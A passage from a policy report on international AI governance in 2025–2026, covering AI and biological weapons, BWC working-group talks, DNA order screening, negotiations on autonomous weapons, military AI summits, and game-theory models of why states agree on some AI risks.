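In September 2024 a Chinese national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework, which warns that AI could greatly reduce the expertise people need to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It advises developers not to train models on sensitive data about these weapons. The second version, published a year later, adds that terrorists and extremists could obtain such knowledge through AI. Both versions are non-binding guidance.

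The biosecurity section of the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan responds to a similar worry. The plan calls for institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. It also calls for government experts to test leading models for biological and other national security risks.

China and the United States therefore have much the same concern about people who want to cause harm but lack the expertise to do it. Both have stated this concern in documents for their own developers and researchers, but neither has made a commitment to the other.

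The summits of 2026 do not appear to have changed that. The AI summit in New Delhi in February dealt mainly with development and access to AI, and it led to no known commitment on biological weapons. No known public outcome of Trump's meetings with Xi singles out biology, and their November declaration with Putin does not cover biology.

COVID-19 may be part of the reason. In May, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a Washington think tank, judged that mutual distrust about the pandemic complicates talks on the misuse of AI. A discussion of who might release a dangerous virus can easily turn into a dispute over who was responsible for COVID-19. CNAS considered military AI the more promising subject for the two governments.

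| Text | Who accepted it | What it contains on biology | Level of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWC, 1972 | About 189 states | A binding ban, defined by purpose; AI not named | Fourth |
| Resolution 1540, 2004 | Binding on all UN members | A duty to pass laws against non-state actors; AI not named | Fourth |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including China and the United States | Concern about AI and biotechnology | First |
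| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Concern about help to non-state actors; respect for existing law; plan for thresholds | Second |
| Blueprint for Action, 2024 | About 60 states, without China | AI should not help spread weapons of mass destruction | Second |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 and 2025 | China alone | Concern; advice to developers | First, where it overlaps with American policy |
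| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | United States alone | Screening of DNA orders; tests of models | First, where it overlaps with Chinese policy |

Russia is missing from all the joint AI texts in the table, though it is bound by the BWC and resolution 1540.

### Trump's plan to verify the treaty with AI

Trump made the only prominent proposal aimed at the fifth level. On 23 September 2025 he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Weeks later, at the General Assembly's First Committee, American diplomats encouraged other countries to join the initiative, according to SIPRI. It is not publicly clear which countries, if any, have joined.

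Trump didn't explain what the system would examine or who would run it. It might search genetic data for signs that somebody has engineered an organism. Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano (2025) suggest this and other uses in *Artificial Intelligence: A Double-Edged Sword in Support and Subversion of the Biological Weapons Convention*, written for the US National Defense University. In a second article a week later, they warn that the same technology could predict what a surveillance system can detect, and so help a state or terrorist group evade it.

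Even very good software would have difficulty applying the general purpose criterion. It might detect that a laboratory had altered a virus, but whether that violated the treaty would depend on why the laboratory did so. A government accused on the basis of the software's results would want to know who had trained it and on what data. If the United States had trained it, Russia and China would have an obvious reason to reject the results. AI could still help human inspectors decide where to look, provided that states had agreed to let them in.

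The United States has not made that easier. At a meeting in February 2026, it proposed that future talks on verification focus on the BWC's first two articles, which ban the weapons and require states to destroy any they have. Many delegations resisted because they wanted a wider scope. At another meeting in August, the United States questioned wording about "legally-binding" measures. The AI system does not appear in CBW Events' detailed reports of either meeting.

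### What the working group is trying to create

Those meetings belong to the Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention, which the BWC's parties set up at their review conference in December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The conference failed to agree on its usual review of the treaty, partly because of allegations that some states were doing weapons-related research, according to a policy brief from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. But the conference did tell the group to find ways to make the treaty more effective "in all its aspects", in a mandate reprinted in the group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025).

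The mandate covers seven subjects: international cooperation, science and technology, confidence-building, compliance and verification, national laws, help for victims of an attack, and the treaty's own institutions. The group had 60 working days over four years to reach consensus on them, and it reports to the next review conference in 2027.

Its proposal most relevant to AI is a scientific advisory mechanism. The BWC has no permanent body of scientists to advise its members on, for example, whether a report of AI-designed viruses should alarm them. Under the draft, a committee of up to 25 experts would work alongside a larger review group, which would report every year. The experts would serve as individuals rather than represent their governments. They could also form temporary groups on specific topics, normally with 60 days' notice. Parts of the design come from the chemical weapons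 treaty's Scientific Advisory Board, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025).

Delegations have disagreed about how independent the scientists should be. Some want the reports to require consensus, although several of these would accept a report that sets out each side of a disagreement. The International Science Council's *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) argues for an independent body that can bring in outside expertise as needed. If one government's expert could block a finding, the mechanism might publish little about AI when governments strongly disagreed.

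A second mechanism would organise help with peaceful biology, such as laboratories and disease surveillance, and pay for it through a trust fund. Delegations have tied it so closely to the scientific mechanism that they reordered paragraphs to give the two decisions the same structure. Countries that mostly import biotechnology want better access to it, while exporters want to keep the right to refuse sales that might contribute to a weapon.

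On compliance, the group would only have the 2027 conference set up another working group to discuss how verification might work. States would still have to negotiate and accept whatever that second group proposed. So even if the first group fully succeeded, the BWC would have no inspectors for years.

### Why the text was late, and who objected

The 2022 conference encouraged the group to finish before the end of 2025, the treaty's fiftieth year in force. By the end of its December 2025 session, the group had reached page 21 of a 29-page draft and agreed on about half of it.

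Guthrie blames much of the delay on Iran, which repeatedly proposed amendments that no other delegation had supported in earlier discussions. At the treaty's annual meeting the following week, Russia objected to the terms on which observers could take part, and the BWC Meeting of States Parties (2025) recorded that members could adopt neither a programme of work nor rules of procedure. About a dozen delegations spoke, and none explicitly supported Russia, according to CBW Events (2025). South Africa warned on behalf of the African members that a lack of real discussion could reduce confidence in the treaty.

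The group moved faster in 2026. By the end of its February session, delegates had provisionally agreed on about 75% of the text. In August, several delegations began by rejecting in the formal meeting what they had accepted in private consultations. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair, Frederico Meyer, asked for compromises: "No more my capital wants, my delegation wants." By the end of that week the agreed share was 93.5%, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

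That figure overstates how close states are to a deal. They agreed to each paragraph on the assumption that they would later accept the whole report, so if they don't adopt it, no state has to honour the individual paragraphs. The remaining few percent of the text also includes some of the oldest disputes. Delegates have not settled whether the new bodies must decide everything by consensus, how much the annual meeting may decide between review conferences, or what to say about sanctions and refused exports.

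Guthrie reports that Iran and Russia are the two delegations that raised objections in recent sessions, while the vast majority broadly support the package. His daily reports show that the United States was also alone on several points. It opposed letting donors that are not parties to the treaty, such as the EU, pay into the trust fund, although every other delegation that spoke was in favour. It alone did not join a compromise on geographical and gender balance among the experts. It also wanted to delete a reference to the Tianjin guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists that American and Chinese academics helped write.

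NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports measurable progress at the August session, especially on the scientific mechanism, but leaves open whether it was enough to finish on time. The tenth and last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, so as of early December the working group has not yet adopted its report.

Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was optimistic, but that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some individual delegates have begun to wonder whether another forum would be better. Guthrie mentions the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. The Protocol would be a natural forum for investigating alleged attacks, and it has no clause on peaceful cooperation for states to bargain over.

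Even if the group succeeds in December, its decisions could take effect too late to be of much use. Meyer warned that the group may need to word them so that the 2027 conference can put them into effect immediately. Otherwise they might have to wait for the next one, in 2032.

### Screening DNA orders and AI models

Governments can reduce the danger at home without waiting for the talks in Geneva. An AI model can give someone instructions but not the biological material, and laboratories often get DNA from companies that make it to order. A company that *screens* its orders compares each requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a worrying match, an employee checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA. The company can then fill the order, refuse it or alert the authorities.

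The US government used its research budget to encourage screening. Under a 2024 framework, scientists with federal money would have had to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to replace the framework within 90 days. The AI Action Plan, published during that period, promised a similar rule with real enforcement, but officials missed the deadline. A condition on federal grants would still not cover customers who pay with private money.

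Britain published screening guidance in 2024, but companies do not have to follow it. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require suppliers to screen. The European Parliament and the member governments must approve the proposal before it becomes law.

Many companies screen voluntarily. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium are often said to account for about 80% of the market. But a malicious customer refused by one company can look for another that doesn't screen, so the members wouldn't necessarily stop 80% of such customers. Some laboratories also own machines that make DNA, so they may not need a supplier.

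AI creates a further problem for software that looks for familiar sequences. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers and their colleagues reported in *Science* that screening programs missed some versions of known toxins that AI had redesigned. They worked with the programs' developers on an update that caught most of them. The study was done on computers and did not show that the redesigned toxins would do harm, but it suggests that governments will need to keep their screening rules up to date.

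Safeguards in AI models act earlier. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, teach a model to refuse certain requests, and run separate filters that block questions or answers. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and the code of practice for complying with it lists biological weapons among those risks. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. Both laws largely let companies choose their own safeguards.

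These rules fit large chatbots best. If a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, users can run it on their own computers and remove its refusals. Many biological design tools are too small for the laws to cover. A workshop summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) found that chatbots and design tools pose different risks, which makes it harder to govern both with one set of rules.

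### Is an international agreement unrealistic?

James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank in Washington, thinks calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons are premature. In an August 2026 article for the center, he sets three conditions for an agreement: the main powers must see the same threat, they must all want to deal with it, and there must be few of them in the negotiations. In his view, China seems to believe it can manage the risk without pausing development, and Russia's thinking is unclear. He also thinks China might negotiate mainly to slow the United States down.

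Lewis considers two possible agreements. The American, Chinese and Russian presidents could promise not to use AI to develop advanced biological weapons, but he thinks they are too preoccupied with other things. Or governments could limit AI systems' capabilities, much as the Missile Technology Control Regime, an export-control arrangement, bases its limits on a missile's range and payload. Lewis says nobody understands AI well enough to write limits that would last. He adds that the main reasons to avoid biological weapons are that they are hard to deliver and may infect the attacker, and that AI doesn't change this. He would rather amend existing agreements.

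One of these points is now weaker, because three months after Lewis wrote, the three presidents issued a joint declaration on nuclear risks, which shows they can find time for a short statement about weapons. A similar declaration on AI and biology would add little to international law, though, because the BWC already binds all three countries.

Lewis's argument also applies better to governments than to terrorists. A general may reject a weapon that could infect his own troops, but a group that wants to kill as many people as possible may not care. Lewis also says that nobody has used a biological weapon apart from two small attacks. That leaves out Japan's attacks in China during the Second World War and the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

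An agreement aimed at private attackers would need much less trust than the ones Lewis describes. David Heslop and Joel Keep made this case in *The 2024 China-US AI Dialogue*, before American and Chinese officials met to discuss AI in 2024. They point out that neither government wants terrorist groups to have AI that helps them build biological or chemical weapons. If China made its DNA companies screen their customers, Chinese citizens would be safer whether or not the United States did the same. Neither side would have to open a military laboratory or slow its AI research.

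Governments would still gain from acting together. A country that requires screening raises costs for its own companies, and customers can order from a country that doesn't. A common minimum standard would remove much of the advantage held by companies in countries without the requirement. States could treat the standard as part of what resolution 1540 already requires, without a new treaty or a list of forbidden AI abilities.

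Amending existing agreements, as Lewis prefers, may be no easier. An amendment to the BWC binds only the parties that accept it, and the working group has taken four years just to get close to making recommendations. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), another Washington think tank, calls the existing international arrangements outdated and under-resourced, and wants governments to strengthen them and create new ones.

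Lewis's argument about state programmes is stronger. A government that wanted a biological weapon could sign a pledge, make every company in the country screen its DNA orders, and still develop the weapon in a military laboratory that produces its own DNA.

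## On which AI questions do the same states divide?

The governments that promise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons and have banned biological ones disagree openly about whether a treaty should restrict autonomous weapons, what rules armies should follow when they use AI, and whether anyone should slow or supervise the development of advanced AI. The sides vary by question. The United States and Russia both oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons, but the United States objected to a resolution on AI governance that Russia put to the UN in November 2026.

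### Talks and votes on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), through which they banned blinding lasers in 1995. In 2019 they agreed on 11 non-binding principles, including that people remain responsible for using such weapons. At the CCW's 2021 review conference, they sent the subject back to a group of government experts instead of ordering negotiations. The United States already preferred a non-binding text and Russia did not want to commit itself in advance, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*.

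CCW decisions need consensus, so supporters of a treaty also raised the subject in the General Assembly's First Committee, which can vote. The committee has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The table takes the 2023 vote from the UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* gives the 2024 vote and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the 2025 vote. Both are from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups. The 2026 vote comes from The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

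| Year | In favour | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report on what states think |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Talks in New York open to all states |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | That the CCW finish the elements of an agreement, with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations on rules |

The requests became much more demanding, but the size of the majority hardly changed, although some of the opponents did. Russia voted against all four resolutions, and in 2023 it said the text would undermine the expert group in Geneva. The United States supported the first two resolutions and opposed the next two, after the government changed in Washington. In October 2026 Belarus, Israel and North Korea also voted against, while China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those abstaining.

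The full Assembly normally votes again in December, and the vote totals change slightly. It adopted the 2025 resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

### What the experts agreed

The expert group met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. States had told it to draft the elements of a possible agreement without deciding whether that agreement would be binding. The group adopted a text by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 countries had agreed to it (Citizen Digital, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026).

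The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, described the text the following week at a preparatory meeting, recorded in the UN's automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text characterises lethal autonomous weapons and confirms that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to them. It requires "control" and "human judgement" so that users of these weapons can comply with that law, and sets out ways to reduce risks and hold people accountable.

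The American delegate said that a shared characterisation had "long eluded us" and praised the paragraphs explaining control and human judgement. The talks on autonomous weapons have therefore at least partly reached the third level of agreement, a shared definition. Nuclear-armed states have no comparable shared explanation of what human control means for nuclear weapons.

The definition is broad, though. The Italian delegate said that people can exercise control "directly or indirectly". That could cover an operator who approves each target, but perhaps also an engineer who set the weapon's limits months earlier. Panama said that the text lacked practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. France wanted more work on how far a system may change the parameters of its own mission, and on when states must repeat a legal review after modifying a weapon. Russia told the same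 meeting that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control.

Austria complained that a few delegations, which it did not name, had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Nicole van Rooijen, the head of Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

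### What each side wants

The United States wants to clarify how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons before doing anything else. In September its delegate asked for a mandate of several years with more sessions, subgroups for legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. By November the United States was proposing a five-year process to write a non-binding instrument.

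Russia also says that existing law fully applies, but it sees no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions. It believes that autonomous weapons have "big advantages" and could reduce the harm that their use causes. Russia calls human control important for complying with the law. It insists on keeping the subject in the CCW, where it has a veto.

China told the September meeting that it supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept, but it did not say whether the rules should be binding. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told AFP that China maintains a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". In 2018 China said it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that few armies would want, namely those that nobody can stop once they start and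 that keep learning by themselves.

Before the November conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the CCW start negotiating rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. Austria argues that without legal clarity, states will develop "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", and that more talks without a mandate to negotiate would not settle anything. South Africa also wants negotiations but warned against moving them to another forum. Switzerland aims for a binding instrument and would accept one that mixes legal and political commitments.

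A majority of the countries at the talks supported binding rules, but fewer called for a strict timetable. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, an article by the American broadcaster NPR, reports that at least 50 did, including France and Germany. France, however, told the September meeting that it would support a mandate to negotiate but would work towards a weaker mandate if consensus required it.

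Britain and India, which also have nuclear weapons, took neither position. Britain asked for a mandate that could win broad support. India called the experts' text a strong foundation but wanted more time for discussion, and warned against stigmatising new technology.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, has the most specific proposal. In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, it describes autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". It wants a treaty to ban those that behave unpredictably or target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Humanitarian law forbids attacking a soldier who is wounded or wants to surrender, but Georgia Haines, an ICRC legal adviser, told NPR that a machine may not understand the signals of either.

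The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the United States drew opposite conclusions from the experts' work. In August, before the last-minute changes, the ICRC called the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty. The American delegate praised the final version but listed questions that needed more time. Both positions are defensible. Negotiators often settle details during treaty talks, but a government that does not want a treaty can always raise another one.

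### The conference of November 2026

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda by objecting to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, take part in the debate. Its delegate nonetheless promised the conference president "full, positive and constructive support". Russia had raised a similar objection at a meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) a year earlier. The Straits Times reports that campaigners suspected Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

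Early on 21 November the parties agreed to spend two years developing an instrument. The mandate uses a softer verb than "negotiate" because some delegations had rejected that word, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group may recommend a legal form for the instrument, including a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the lack of a decision on legal form to opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel.

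The day before, the US treasury secretary had said on television that Trump and Xi agreed at Shenzhen that humans should be involved in major military operations. Any such agreement did not lead the United States to accept a binding rule in Geneva.

Supporters of a treaty gained a mandate that covers the instrument itself and gives a date, whereas the previous one covered only the elements of an instrument. Opponents avoided any commitment to binding rules, although the United States got two years instead of the five it had proposed. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

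Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian diplomat who also chairs the BWC's working group, said after the conference that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". The CCW will still need consensus when the two years end, so the United States, Russia or Israel could block a binding protocol.

### The summits on military AI

Military AI includes autonomous weapons as well as software that sorts intelligence, plans supplies or recommends targets. Since 2023, governments have discussed military AI as a whole at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which produce voluntary texts.

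At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a Call to Action. The Dutch hosts had not invited Russia. The Seoul summit in September 2024 produced the more detailed Blueprint for Action, which includes the sentence on human control of nuclear decisions. About 60 states, including the United States, endorsed the Blueprint, but China did not.

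Support fell sharply at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the declaration, and the United States and China were not among them. The text was moderate, affirming human responsibility for weapons that use AI and encouraging clear chains of command, testing and training.

Neither the United States nor China is known to have given a detailed public reason. Delegates told Reuters at the time that strained relations between the United States and Europe had made some countries reluctant to sign joint texts. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but fear that their adversaries will restrict themselves less. These comments may explain the poor turnout in general, but they are not official explanations from either country.

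The United States had voted against the UN's 2025 resolution on military AI largely because it rejects UN control over AI. That objection can't fully explain its decision at the A Coruña summit, which would not have given the UN any authority over American forces. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists five states that opposed the 2025 resolution and five that abstained, and China is not among them.

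The resolution led to the first UN meeting on military AI, held in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as an informal exchange between governments and non-governmental organisations. Unlike the summits, it was open to all UN members, but it did not involve negotiations.

### Who should control advanced AI?

Disputes over civilian AI divide the same governments differently. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, France and India, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and the United Kingdom refused, for different reasons. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The British government said the text wasn't clear enough about global governance and did too little to address national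 security.

China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang also proposed a new World AI Cooperation Organization and warned that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies. The United States rejects global governance of AI. At a Security Council meeting in September 2026, its representative opposed handing responsibility for AI to international organisations, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that the opposing position would help some major powers keep their technological lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony", according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

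The United States and China had found it easier to agree at the UN in 2024. The General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March and a Chinese one on helping developing countries use AI in July, both without a vote. Neither resolution covered military uses.

In November 2026 a Russian draft on non-military AI split the Second Committee, which deals with economic questions. Russia wrote it with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. The draft opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and corporations and calls for wider access for developing nations, according to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). It also says states should protect human rights throughout the life of an AI system.

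The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reports 42 abstentions, but EconoTimes reports 47, citing a UN press release. The United States and the European Union objected to the draft. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, accused Western countries of using pretexts to delay decisions, particularly on sharing technology. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

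None of these texts specifies how fast companies should develop AI. The most prominent proposal to slow down came from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. His *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating globally. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself.

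President Trump rejected the idea. Within days he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios. The Associated Press later reported his promise never to "stifle" AI. He had told the UN that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to stay there, CNews reports. But he accepted some voluntary controls, and at the end of September he signed an accord with six technology companies on internal safeguards and outside auditors. China's call for restrictions does not amount to support for Amodei's position either, because Beijing is not known to have offered to slow its own laboratories.

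The dispute over advanced chips has gone on longest. In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. Japan and the Netherlands later restricted exports of some chipmaking equipment. The United States argues that the chips could strengthen China's armed forces. China says the United States is misusing national security to hold back its development.

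Trump has since relaxed part of the policy. In December 2025 he said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its newest, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The US government makes such changes alone. The two governments have no joint text on which chips a country may withhold or why, so they have not reached even the first level of agreement on this question.

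### How the five questions compare

UN votes alone are a poor guide to where states divide on AI. The 2026 resolution on autonomous weapons received far more support than resolution 80/23 on nuclear command, but several of the states best able to build autonomous weapons refuse to negotiate binding rules on them.

Autonomous weapons rank above nuclear decisions in the table because experts from 128 states agreed on a description of the weapons and of human control, but no state has promised to change its weapons as a result.

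| Question | Highest level reached | Latest UN vote: for, against, abstaining | Capable states outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear decisions | Second: seven of the nine nuclear-armed states support human control | 118–9–44, General Assembly, December 2025 | Israel and North Korea have stated no position |
| AI and biological weapons | Fourth for the ban; second for AI, or first if China is included | Adopted without a vote in 2024, on strengthening the BWC | Israel is outside the BWC; China and Russia are outside the 2024 Seoul ministerial statement |
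| Autonomous weapons | Third, in part: a non-binding text by experts | 163–5–9, First Committee, October 2026 | The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against negotiations; China abstained |
| Responsible military AI | Second: voluntary principles, with 35 states endorsing the latest text | 167–5–5, General Assembly, December 2025 | The United States and China are outside the latest text; Russia has endorsed none |
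| Pace and control of advanced AI | First: shared concern about some risks, but none about pace or chips | 79–57–47, Second Committee, November 2026 | The United States rejects global governance; neither it nor China has agreed to slow down |

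## Why do some AI risks attract agreement and others not?

States tend to agree on an AI risk when keeping the promise would require little of them. This explanation fits the nuclear and biological cases better than the alternatives, though five cases are too few to prove much. It does not explain why states that make a promise refuse to let anyone check it. That refusal depends more on what else inspectors would see.

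### Five explanations

Governments may keep most of their treaties because they mostly sign ones they can easily keep. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) raised this suspicion in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, after some scholars had concluded from the high rate of compliance that international law needs little enforcement. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals. She hears roughly as few mistakes at its concerts as at those in a rival district that made no cuts, and decides that rehearsals are useless, although the orchestras in her district have probably switched to easier music.

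A treaty's *depth of cooperation* is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. SALT II, the American-Soviet arms agreement of 1979, was shallow because it allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. The later START treaty looks deeper because it cut warheads by about 40%, but the Soviet Union was collapsing, so nobody knows how many it would have kept without the treaty. The promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches seems closer to SALT II. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, writes that governments have found an AI that launches nuclear weapons by itself "relatively easy to disavow".

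Another explanation is that states agree where an older norm already exists. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald (1999) argues that nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945 partly because leaders came to see nuclear use as unacceptable. She calls the usual explanation, deterrence, "either wrong or incomplete". Price and Tannenwald make the same argument about chemical weapons in *Norms and Deterrence*. The nuclear norm took time to form. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2025) notes that the Eisenhower administration seriously considered using atomic weapons to end the Korean War. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald attributes the norm partly to a worldwide grassroots movement.

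Rivals may also agree because a third party threatens them all. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of China and the United States agreeing to fight cryptocurrency money laundering. Neither government gains when criminals in the other country succeed.

States may also agree because the weapon has little military use. This overlaps with the idea that the promise is easy to make, but a promise can be easy for other reasons, for instance because a government can't afford the weapon. A weapon that is useless to an army can still attract a terrorist group.

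Finally, states may agree when each can check that the other is complying without learning its secrets. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) consider the difficulty of doing this the main obstacle to arms control in general.

### Two payoff tables

Two tables compare a promise that requires a government to give up little with one that requires it to give up a lot. The numbers are invented, and higher is better. In each cell, the first number is the government's payoff and the second is its rival's.

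The first table is about delegating nuclear launch to a machine.

| | Rival keeps humans in charge | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| **Government keeps humans in charge** | 4, 4 | 1, 2 |
| **Government automates** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

A government that automates alone gets only 2, because its own machine might start a war by mistake. Its rival faces the same danger and gets 1. The government does better by keeping humans in charge whether its rival also keeps them (4 against 2) or automates (1 against 0). It would therefore keep humans in charge without any agreement, and it loses nothing by promising to.

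The second table is about autonomous weapons.

| | Rival refrains | Rival uses them |
|---|---|---|
| **Government refrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Government uses them** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here the government does better by using the weapons whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival refrains, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival uses them. The rival reasons the same way, so both use the weapons and get 2, although both would get 3 if they refrained. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. A promise to refrain doesn't change these numbers, so each side expects the other to break it.

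The dilemma is easier to resolve if the two governments face the same choice every year and would notice cheating soon enough. Suppose both would use the weapons from then on once either discovered cheating. A government that gives each year 90% as much weight as the year before would then refrain if it could hide its cheating for six years, but would cheat if it could hide it for seven.

Whether states agree also depends on how much the agreement requires of them. In a model of tariffs, Downs and colleagues found that a threat to abandon cooperation for two periods could enforce a 5% cut. Even a threat to abandon it forever could not enforce a cut of more than about 37%. As the cuts grew, the temptation to cheat rose faster than the benefit of cooperating.

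Real governments do not know these numbers and may disagree about them. A leader who feared that a surprise attack would kill everyone able to order retaliation might rate automation well above 2. Soviet leaders had that fear when they built Perimeter, but they are thought to have kept officers in the bunker.

### Why early warning is harder than launch

Software that helps detect an attack has a clearer benefit than software that orders one. A government might gain a few minutes, or catch a false alarm that its staff would have missed. The first payoff table can include this benefit by adding it to the payoff of any government that automates. A government that keeps humans in charge of assessing warnings still gets 4 if its rival does the same and 1 if not.

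| Advantage from automating | Payoff for automating alone | Payoff if both automate | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (launch) | 2 | 0 | Keep humans, whatever the rival does |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | Do the same as the rival |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | Automate, whatever the rival does |

When the advantage is 3, early warning is a prisoners' dilemma, like autonomous weapons. Both governments automate and get 3 each, although each would get 4 if both kept humans in charge.

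The middle row is an *assurance game*. Each government wants to keep humans in charge if its rival does, but does not want to be the only one. With an advantage of 1.5, it should keep humans in charge only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 50%. That threshold is 20% with an advantage of 1.2 and 90% with an advantage of 1.9. So if AI improves, the same two governments could need more trust in each other to keep humans in charge.

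This would explain why the Chinese, Indian and Pakistani promises cover the decision but not the systems behind it. It fits the three Western powers less well, because they did promise human involvement in the actions that inform a decision. But "involvement" is vague enough to let them automate much of that work, so the promise may not restrict them much either.

In 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the sentence their governments published goes no further. Writers sometimes describe the agreement more broadly. Bucknall and colleagues, for example, write that the two leaders agreed to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control systems. A promise to keep AI out of the rest of nuclear command, control and communications would have been much harder to get.

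A War on the Rocks article (2026) on the American-Chinese AI talks points out that AI in early warning may add to the danger of nuclear war even if people keep the launch decision. Both governments would lose from a war that began with a faulty warning. But the benefit of better warning goes only to the government that has it, while its rival shares the risk, so a government can worry about AI in early warning and still build it.

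### Seeing enough without seeing too much

Coe and Vaynman examine why two rivals don't agree to stop an arms race when stopping would save them money. Each could let in the other's inspectors to check for cheating, so fear of cheating does not fully explain it. Inspection is itself a risk, because an inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden weapons also learns how to attack it.

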